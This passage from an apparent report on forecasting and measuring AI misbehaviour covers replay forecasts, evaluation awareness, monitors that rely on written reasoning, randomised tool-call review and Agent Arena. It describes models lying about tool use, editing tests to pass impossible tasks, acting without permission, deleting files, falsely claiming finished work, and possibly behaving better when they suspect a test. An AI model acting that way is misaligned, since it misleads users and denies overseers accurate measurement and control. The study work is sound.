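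- No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's conversations at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the measured rates, so Williams and colleagues call these forecasts "outcome-blinded". After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the baselines. Correcting both made the replay look worse relative to the baselines.

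| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The study therefore does not support the first hypothesis. The second has narrow support, and Williams and colleagues say the final result does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The Challenging Prompts forecasts also extrapolate from a line fitted to just three earlier models, and some were easy to beat. For help with non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 11.4.

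The p-values come from a score that measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. The team averaged this score over all categories, so a few common faults with large errors dominate the result. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
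| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The replay did best on lying about tools, which tripled almost exactly as forecast. But its errors on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success, so it lost to "no change" on the average score. Without those two categories it would have won, and without lying about tools it would have lost by more than twice as much. The result depends too heavily on these three categories to show whether the method is better than assuming no change.

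The third hypothesis fared better, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is one retrospective success. GPT-5.1 had introduced calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit, applied to a replay of GPT-5.1, would have caught this before release. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the deployments, so it was fairly easy to find.

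### Predicting whether a fault becomes more common

A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a fault will become more or less common than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues pooled three launches (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and looked at the nine kinds of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also cover. In 13 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). With the other categories included, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of such cases.

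Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

A company can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't use the 92% to judge how far to trust a particular forecast. A more practical measure, calculated from the published rates, is how often the replay got the direction right when it forecast a change of at least that size. It forecast such a change in 12 of the 27 cases and was right about the direction in 10 of those 12. That is still a good record, though the sample is small.

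The same selection favors the replay in the comparison with "no change", since a prediction of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than that prediction to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

OpenAI's summary compares the method with these baselines only for the large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* likewise reports the 92% but omits that the forecasts did not beat "no change" overall.

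### Why the calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

Across the three launches, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 10. Forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the robot simulators, a correlation that pools different tasks can overstate a method's accuracy. Some faults are hundreds of times as common as others under every model, so even last year's rates would correlate strongly with this year's.

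The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. The forecast also implied that the fault was disappearing, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

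forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / actual rate).

The first factor compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares a replay with real use on the same kind of prefixes, so it measures how well the replay reproduces ChatGPT's software and tools. In causal terms, an error in the second factor is a failure of consistency, because the reply in the replay comes from a somewhat different system.

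Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from the software and tools. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a tool, so a poor copy of the browser could plausibly affect it more than it affects most other faults.

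The factor of 2.5 is the best available evidence that the new model's influence on earlier turns does not matter much, and it is far stronger than any guarantee from the total variation limit. But it comes from one pair of similar models, and the team could calculate it only after the release. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

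Prefixes can also go out of date even when the model stays the same. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

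A forecast is less reliable if the model recognises the replay as a test and behaves better than usual. To measure this, the team gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. Other monitors checked the reasoning the model wrote before replying, one for statements that the model was taking an alignment test and another for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

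| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The traditional tests were mostly recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

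These figures are encouraging, but they come from replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect the difference.

### Imitating the tools that an agent uses

Replaying a coding agent is harder. Its next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other services, and those files and services have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to anticipate.

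Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult four sources:

- The original run, so that an identical tool call would get an identical result, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the imitator could run commands.
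- A database of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

Another model tested the realism by trying to pick the real continuation when shown a real and a replayed one in random order. The replay passed as real 11.6% of the time with none of these sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure depends on the ability of the judge, a prompted version of GPT-5.4. A realistic result can also be wrong, as with the simulated household tasks in the previous section. Comparing the replay's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. The team also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report whether the forecast was correct.

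### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has continued to use the method and lists it among its regular measurements in *How we measure alignment* (2026). The most detailed later example is in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the final turn of each. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

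Astra received 34 level 3 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the counts are treated as independent, they are consistent with a true reduction of between about 30% and 69%. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

The 53% is less certain for two reasons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so its lower rate does not by itself show that the replay was easier to recognise, and OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and replayed traffic. Even so, Astra may have behaved better than usual where it suspected a test. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, it still found 57%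 fewer level-3 flags for Astra, but this check detects only awareness that the model puts into words. The judge in the realism test also picked the replayed Astra run as the real one only 42.6% of the time, somewhat below chance.

The other difficulty is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor were less than half as good at catching severe misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models could be equally bad. More replays would not reveal this, because the monitor would make the same mistakes on them.

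### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot repeat these studies because the conversations are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

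It is surprising that such old conversations work at all. One reason may be that many of them are short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the conversations in its WildChat sample had no more than two user messages. In a conversation that short, the old model has written little or nothing for the new one to respond to. Most of the difference between old and new prefixes then comes from what people ask about, and much of that may have changed slowly.

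The forecasts were far worse for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. In an analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors for six such faults were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

External evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found the greatest loss for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how unsure the model was.

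Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common failures such as made-up facts largely determine both rankings. The correlation could also mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, but that is a less cautious explanation. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may rate other OpenAI models too favorably.

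### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

A replay can find only faults that occur in it. If a fault has probability p per conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a million replayed conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per million. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300 failures a day.

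OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. An unreliable grader makes rare failures even harder to rule out. If it recognises half of the failures, a million replays with no detected failures cannot rule out a true rate of 6 per million.

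Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a dangerous reply can arise only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of all conversations. A million replays of those conversations without a dangerous reply would imply a rate of at most about 3 per million among them, and about 3 per 100 million overall. The correction is an importance weight on the prefix, which is manageable because the company chose the sampling probabilities. But the calculation fails if dangerous replies can also arise in other kinds of conversations that the company did not think to check.

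Choosing prefixes carefully does not help when the new model can do something the old one could not. If the shop's new agent is the first that can issue large refunds, no old conversation contains a customer who has received one and is asking for another.

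## Randomised experiments inside and across agent runs

A replay can show how often a new model would write a bad reply, but not whether the customer's problem would be solved. An experiment on running agents can, because it follows each case to its end. Researchers can randomise many decisions within a run, such as whether to check each tool call, or a single decision per run, such as which model to use.

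### A coin toss at every decision

Randomising many decisions per person is common in mobile health, which uses phones and wearable devices to encourage healthy behaviour. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposes the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant again each time the device could act, often hundreds or thousands of times. For example, *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital treatments, describes a trial for people trying not to smoke. Participants regularly report on their phones how strong their urge to smoke is. After each report, the phone sends a prompt with probability 1/2, unless the person is driving. The outcome is whether the person lapses in the next three hours.

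An ordinary app might send prompts mainly when the urge is strong, which would make the prompts look harmful. The coin toss prevents this because, on average, it balances urges, moods and all other factors present before the toss, recorded or not, between times with and without a prompt. Earlier prompts may have affected the urge, but this causes no bias because the phone tosses a new coin after recording the urge. Sequential exchangeability therefore holds by design, and so does overlap, except while people are driving.

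Repeated randomisation yields a lot of data per person. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which a four-month trial could randomise more than 100 times for each participant. *Personalizing digital mental health* reports a 60-day trial that each day randomised both the text message (one of six kinds, or none) and the time of day (one of three). Participants rated their mood three hours later.

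*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effects that such trials can estimate. Given a rule for what happens afterwards, a causal excursion effect compares two brief departures from the trial's protocol, such as sending a prompt now and not sending one. It averages over many histories, whereas the blip effect, from Robins's work in the 1990s, is the same kind of comparison for one particular history.

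### Randomising the review of tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues applied this design to AI agents. In their experiment on τ-bench's retail tasks, the support agent was either GPT-5 nano or Claude Haiku 5.5. A coin toss determined whether each proposed tool call ran directly or went first to a reviewer, the language model GPT-6 Luna.

The reviewer saw the shop's rules and the conversation but could not search the database. It could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. The agent then continued, with a new coin toss for its next proposal. Each agent completed 2,280 runs, ten on each of 228 tasks.

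In the smoking trial the outcome arrives within three hours, but here it arrives only at the end of the run. A review can change which tool calls the agent proposes later, and how many. Its effect therefore depends on what happens to those later calls, so the definition of a blip effect has to specify a policy for them:

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h].

Here Y_t(1; π) is the final outcome if the reviewer checks the current call and policy π decides about all later ones. Y_t(0; π) is the outcome if the current call goes through unchecked and π again decides about the rest. For a group G of decisions, such as all proposed cancellations, the average blip is

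τ(G; π) = E[sum of b(H_t; π) over the decisions in G] / E[number of decisions in G],

where both averages are over the runs in the experiment. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities:

- The blip with later reviews randomised, τ(G; g), where g is the coin-toss policy of the experiment.
- The blip with no later review, τ(G; 0).
- The policy gain, Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π_0), where π_G reviews every call in G and no others, and π_0 never reviews anything.

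Suppose every run of the shop's agent has two tool calls, an order lookup and then a cancellation, and a coin flip determines whether each one is reviewed.

| Order lookup | Cancellation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Not reviewed | 60% |
| Reviewed | Not reviewed | 80% |
| Not reviewed | Reviewed | 75% |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 85% |

Reviewing the cancellation adds 15 percentage points if the lookup was not reviewed, but only 5 if it was, because the two reviews catch some of the same mistakes. The three quantities therefore differ.

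| Calls under study | Blip, later reviews randomised | Blip, no later review | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookups | 15 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Cancellations | 10 points | 10 points | 15 points |

When later reviews are randomised, reviewing the lookup raises the success rate by 15 points, from 67.5% to 82.5%. With no later review, the gain is 20 points, because nothing else would catch the agent's mistakes. The blip for cancellations averages a 15-point effect when the lookup was not reviewed and a 5-point effect when it was, since the reviewer had checked the lookup in half of the runs. But a company that reviews only cancellations gains the full 15 points.

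None of these figures includes the cost of reviewing. Reviewing both calls would gain 25 points but take twice as many reviews.

### Estimating the blip when later reviews are random

The blip with later reviews randomised is the easiest to estimate because the experiment already follows that policy after the current decision. The analyst only has to compare the final outcomes of runs with and without a review at the current decision. Each importance weight is 2, no matter how many tool calls follow.

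To gain precision, Sawarni and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator. For each decision they calculate

D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + 2A × (Y − m(h, 1)) − 2(1 − A) × (Y − m(h, 0)),

then average D over the decisions in the group. A is 1 if the reviewer checked the call and 0 otherwise, and m(h, 1) and m(h, 0) are the predicted final outcomes with and without a review. The factor 2 is 1 divided by the coin's probability, which is known exactly, so poor predictions cannot bias the estimate.

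Decisions in the same run share one outcome, so 20 tool calls in one conversation are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The confidence intervals allow for this by using the run as the unit of observation.

### Structural nested mean models

The other two quantities concern policies that few runs in the experiment followed. If each of the 2,280 runs had ten more tool calls after a decision, the coin flips would leave all ten unreviewed in only about two runs.

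Sawarni and colleagues avoid this problem with a structural nested mean model, a method that Robins used in 1994 for trials in which participants do not keep to their assigned treatment. The model is a formula for the blip effect:

b(h; π) = β_1 × f_1(h) + β_2 × f_2(h) + …

Each f is a feature of the history, such as whether the agent is proposing a cancellation or whether an earlier call returned an error, and each β is a coefficient that the analyst estimates. The retail model has 24 features, with separate coefficients for four phases of the conversation, such as the phase before the agent has identified the customer. The analyst assumes that the effect of a review follows this formula but makes no assumption about how customers behave or how often the agent succeeds without review.

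The estimation method, g-estimation, can work backwards from the last decision. In the shop's example, the blip for a cancellation review is 15 − 10R, where R is 1 if the reviewer checked the lookup and 0 if not. The analyst estimates the 15 and the 10 from the experiment, then subtracts the effect of every cancellation review from the outcome. The 85% success rate after two reviews becomes 80%, and the 75% after a cancellation review alone becomes 60%. The corrected rate is 80% if the reviewer checked the lookup and 60% if not, so the blip for a lookup review, with no later review, is 20 points. This estimate uses every run, including those with a later review.

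A similar correction gives the value of a whole review policy:

V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)],

where the sum runs over all tool calls in a run. The formula adds a blip when the policy would have reviewed a call and the coin did not, and subtracts one in the opposite case. To evaluate "review only cancellations", the analyst needs the lookup's blip when a cancellation review will follow, which is 85 − 75 = 10 points.

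| Reviewed in the experiment | Solved | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither call | 60% | +15 | 75% |
| Lookup only | 80% | −10 + 5 | 75% |
| Cancellation only | 75% | none | 75% |
| Both calls | 85% | −10 | 75% |

All four groups give the policy's true value, 75%. The blip for a lookup was 20 points when no review followed and is 10 points here, so each policy needs its own fitted model.

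The weak point is the choice of features. If the analyst leaves out R and assumes that reviewing a cancellation always has the same effect, the model estimates that effect at 10 points. It also estimates the lookup's blip with no later review at 15 points instead of 20, and the gain from reviewing only cancellations at 10 points instead of 15.

The same faulty model gives exactly the right answers, 15 and 10 points, when later reviews are random, so an analyst who checked it against the doubly robust estimates would not detect the fault. Sawarni and colleagues suggest using that comparison to help choose features, but warn that agreement does not prove a model correct for other policies. Their retail features include whether an earlier review changed a proposal, which would capture much of the dependence in this example. But they chose the features by hand, and the confidence intervals for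 blips with no later review and for policy gains are reliable only if the model is correct.

### Nine review policies tested directly

Sawarni and colleagues also tested their estimates against direct measurements. They chose nine policies for reviewing GPT-5 nano, each covering one kind of tool call, such as fetching order details or handing the customer to a human. They ran each policy 456 times on the retail tasks and measured its gain in success rate over never reviewing. They then estimated the same nine gains from the 2,280 randomised runs.

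Both methods estimated a positive gain for every policy. The two confidence intervals overlapped in all nine cases, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval in eight.

This is good evidence that the method has no large errors, but the test could miss moderate ones. If the never-review baseline also had 456 runs, the margin of error for each direct estimate could be as large as 6.5 percentage points. The intervals could then overlap even if the model was wrong by several points. The nine comparisons are also not independent. Each gain is measured against the same baseline, so an unlucky set of baseline runs would shift all nine direct estimates together.

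Testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the baseline. A tenth policy would take another 456, but the randomised data can evaluate further policies of this kind without any new runs.

The effects of individual reviews varied with the agent. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing helped for both lookups and database changes. When tools were considered separately, the evidence of a benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing lookups was close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

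### One promising tool among 33

ToolSandbox is a simulated phone on which an agent does tasks such as sending messages, editing contacts and setting reminders. The score measures how closely a run meets the task's requirements, with partial credit. Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs per agent and used them to study 33 tools and 49 groups of decisions.

With GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within this group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A company that looked only at the group estimate might decide not to review any of these calls, even though calls to the timestamp tool could be well worth reviewing.

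But the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. If reviewing had no effect on anything, we would expect two or three of 49 such intervals to exclude zero. The interval for the timestamp tool corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while the simplest correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. That correction is too strict because the groups overlap, but it is still best to treat the result as a lead. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate randomised trial, with the comparison chosen in advance.

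### When adversarial feedback does most damage

The same design can locate an agent's weak points. ImpossibleBench gives a coding agent problems whose tests sometimes contradict each other, so that no honest solution can pass. The agent may submit up to six solutions, or stop and report the contradiction. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent received neutral feedback or adversarial feedback that encouraged it to break the rules. The outcome was whether the run ended in a detected violation, such as an edit to the tests. The analysis covered 1,218 runs of Qwen3.5 Flash.

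| Situation when the feedback arrived | Increase in violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| One attempt left | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80%, but not all, passing | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The feedback seems to be more harmful on the last attempt, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a difference of 6.1 points, with an interval of about −1 to 13. The evidence is stronger for a difference between runs that were far from passing and runs that were close, which is 5.4 points (about 1 to 9).

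The coin flip makes each effect causal, but it does not randomise how many attempts are left. Only runs without a success, a report or a detected violation reach the last attempt, and they probably include a large share of the contradictory problems. The larger effect at the last attempt could therefore come from the kind of problem rather than the pressure of a last chance.

ImpossibleBench also provides an extreme example of the difference between a blip and a policy gain. One group consists of decisions made after the agent has already received adversarial feedback. A policy of sending such feedback only to this group would never send any, because a run can't enter the group without earlier feedback. The policy's gain is therefore zero, however large the blip.

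### The reviewer's policy and the agent's policy

These experiments evaluate rules for intervening, not the agent. The results for lookups confirm that the estimates do not carry over between agents. The estimates are also specific to one reviewer. An employee with access to the database might catch mistakes that GPT-6 Luna could not see, or might approve calls too quickly.

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested fairly small models on benchmarks that leading models may have largely solved. Reviews might help a stronger agent less, or help in different places. They also fixed the decision points in advance. It might be more useful to intervene when an agent contradicts itself or sounds too confident, but an experiment would first need a reliable way to detect these behaviours.

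Their method is still useful before some kinds of deployment. A company that has settled on an agent can use a randomised experiment to choose a review policy before putting it in place. To compare agents, the company has to randomise which agent does the work.

### Agent Arena

Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, began doing this in public in June 2026. Its Agent Arena lets people choose their own task, such as building a website or researching a question, and assigns each session a model at random without telling the user which one. In one week the platform handled 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, with an average of about 16 tool calls per session.

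A single randomisation is enough here because the model is the treatment. The model generates every message and tool call, so the recorded histories and user reactions result from its own behaviour. The analysis doesn't have to multiply probability ratios over the run, so a session with 500 tool calls is as easy to analyse as one with five.

Arena defines a model's effect as the difference between its average outcome and the average over all models:

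effect of model t = E[Y(t)] − E[Y].

The second average gives every model equal weight. In practice some models receive more sessions than others, so each session i gets an importance weight

w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i),

where T_i is the model that served the session, p_i is the probability with which the platform chose it, and q is its share in the equal-weight baseline. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of model t's sessions minus the weighted average of all sessions. This is weighted importance sampling with a single decision.

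For example, suppose model A receives half of all sessions and models B and C a quarter each, with success rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The raw average is 67.5%, but the weights correct it to 70%. Relative to the corrected average, the three models' effects are −10, 0 and +10 percentage points.

If a model with a success rate of 90% joins, the baseline rises to 75% and A's effect falls to −15, although A has not changed. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduce the company's announcements, Arena addressed this on 18 November 2026 by anchoring scores to a fixed set of established models. By then it had data from more than 10.9 million sessions.

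The weights cannot correct for changes over time, because a model has zero probability of selection before it joins and so has no outcomes from earlier users and their tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Comparing models only over periods when both were available would be cleaner.

Arena's general method could also randomise the system prompt, the tools and other components, each independently. At launch, Arena randomised only the main model.

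### Measuring success from what users do

No answer key exists for tasks that users invent, so Arena infers success from what happens in the session. Its November 2026 help page lists four signals, which count equally towards the overall score:

- Task Completion, based on whether users finally approve or disapprove of the work.
- Praise vs Complaint, based on whether users' messages contain more praise or more complaints.
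- Steerability, which concerns how well the model deals with corrections.
- Bash Reliability, based on how often the model's own mistakes make a command fail.

Random assignment does not guarantee a fair comparison on such signals. Until 30 September, Steerability counted only what happened after a user corrected the model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that models earned no credit for getting things right the first time and had more chances to pass if they made more mistakes.

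Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A makes 20 mistakes, 15 of them easy to fix, and repairs only those 15. B makes five mistakes, all hard to fix, and repairs one. A repairs 75% of its mistakes and B only 20%, yet B leaves four unrepaired and A leaves five. The coin toss made the models' tasks comparable but not their mistakes, because each model's behaviour determines which mistakes occur. Adjusting for frustration in the shop's log causes a similar error.

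Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October it made a similar change to the signal for command-line errors, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong. Task Completion may have a related weakness, because it depends on users pressing a button. If users disappointed by one model tend to leave without pressing anything, that model's approval rate will look too high.

The choice of signals also affects the ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead on Task Completion, with 1,346 points against 1,338. A company that cared only about finished tasks would have little reason to prefer Fable, whose median cost per task is about four times Sonnet's.

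The platform may switch to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable, which complicates the experiment. Crediting the whole session to the original model would hide some of its failures, and dropping the session would remove a case in which it did badly. The cleanest solution is to compare models as originally assigned and count each switch as a failure of the original model.

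### Misbehaviour in live sessions

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index covering 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. It measures how often a model acts without permission, attributes to users statements or choices they did not make, or claims to have finished work that it has not. These faults resemble those in OpenAI's replays, but in Arena's data the model produced the entire session, so the index includes faults that build up over many steps.

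The earlier version of the index relied partly on user objections, so it could miss an unauthorised action that nobody noticed. Since 17 November, language models from several companies have reviewed each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them agree. Measured failure rates generally rose, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's errors, but not of errors they share.

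### Why live trials come late

Agent Arena estimates how well a model serves the people who use Arena. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair for those users, but it does not make them representative of other groups. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks in the week described at launch, and the shop's customers have different problems.

The more basic limit is that the experiment needs real people to use the model on real work. Arena reports that some agents deleted files without permission, for example, but it could count these failures only because they had happened in users' sessions. Agent Arena therefore cannot replace a forecast made before a model reaches any users.

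The boundary can come before a model's public release. Arena's April 2026 policy lets developers test unreleased models on the platform under anonymous labels. The policy predates Agent Arena and may not have been written with it in mind, but one example session in Arena's launch post lists an "Anonymous model", which made 494 tool calls while working on the autopilot of an underwater vehicle. A developer could therefore learn how a model performs before announcing it, but the people in the trial would already be exposed to its mistakes.

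## Combining logs and trials to judge a model without a full trial

Few companies could run a trial on the scale of Agent Arena for every new version of a model. But a company may have more limited data, such as an experiment with a few hundred users, a few hundred careful ratings, or the results of a trial of an earlier model. Researchers have developed ways to use each of these to evaluate a model that has had no full trial.

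### When users choose their own model

Jin and Syrgkanis start with a log in which users picked the model themselves. They add a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay in which each model generates new outputs for stored requests.

Their causal graph has five variables: the request X, the user's hidden traits U, the model A, its output M and the outcome Y. The traits influence both the choice of model and the outcome, so comparing models by their logged outcomes is misleading. The graph has no arrow from U to M, because the model receives only the request, and no direct arrow from A to Y, because users are assumed to react to what the model wrote and not to its name.

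Suppose a news site offers two summarising models. Model A writes a short summary for 80% of articles and model B for 20%. Half of the readers are easygoing and half are demanding.

| Readers | Satisfied with a short summary | Satisfied with a long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 90% | 80% |
| Demanding | 30% | 60% |

If everybody used A, 62% of readers would be satisfied, compared with 68% if everybody used B. But 80% of the easygoing readers choose A and 80% of the demanding ones choose B, so in the log A satisfies 77.6% of its users and B satisfies 59.6%.

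Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The replay produces outputs as the model would in real use, and the experiment contains outputs of every kind that the replay produces.
- A given kind of user reacts to a given output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after launch.
- Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits do not affect the output.
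- The requests in the experiment are typical of those the model will receive.

Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment for request x and output m. The theorem gives the value of model a as

V(a) = E[r(X, M)],

where X is a typical request and M is model a's replayed output for it.

The proof has four steps, shown here using the example and assuming that all articles are alike. Random assignment gives each model the same mix of readers, and the models have no information about who is reading, so the readers of short summaries in the experiment are half easygoing and half demanding, as are the readers of long ones. Short summaries satisfy 60% of their readers and long ones 70%. The third assumption lets the site use these two scores for readers after launch. The replay shows that B writes 20% short summaries and 80% long ones, so its value is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%. With more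 than one kind of article, the last step would average over the kinds, using the fifth assumption.

None of this uses the log. If the site took its scores from the log, short summaries would get 70.8% and long ones 66.4%, because most of the short ones went to easygoing readers. Combining those scores with the replay would put A ahead of B, 69.9% to 67.3%.

The experiment could also compare the two models directly, without replay, but replay makes the comparison more precise because readers of A's short summaries help to score B's short summaries. With 200 readers, replay reduces the standard error of the difference between the models from 6.7 percentage points to 4.0. The theorem applies only to models that took part in the experiment, but the same reasoning would extend to a new model if the experiment contained outputs like the new model's.

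This gain depends on "short" and "long" capturing everything about a summary that matters to readers. Real outputs almost never repeat word for word, so an analyst has to predict r from features of the text. The theorem does not protect against errors in those predictions.

### Six ways to use the log

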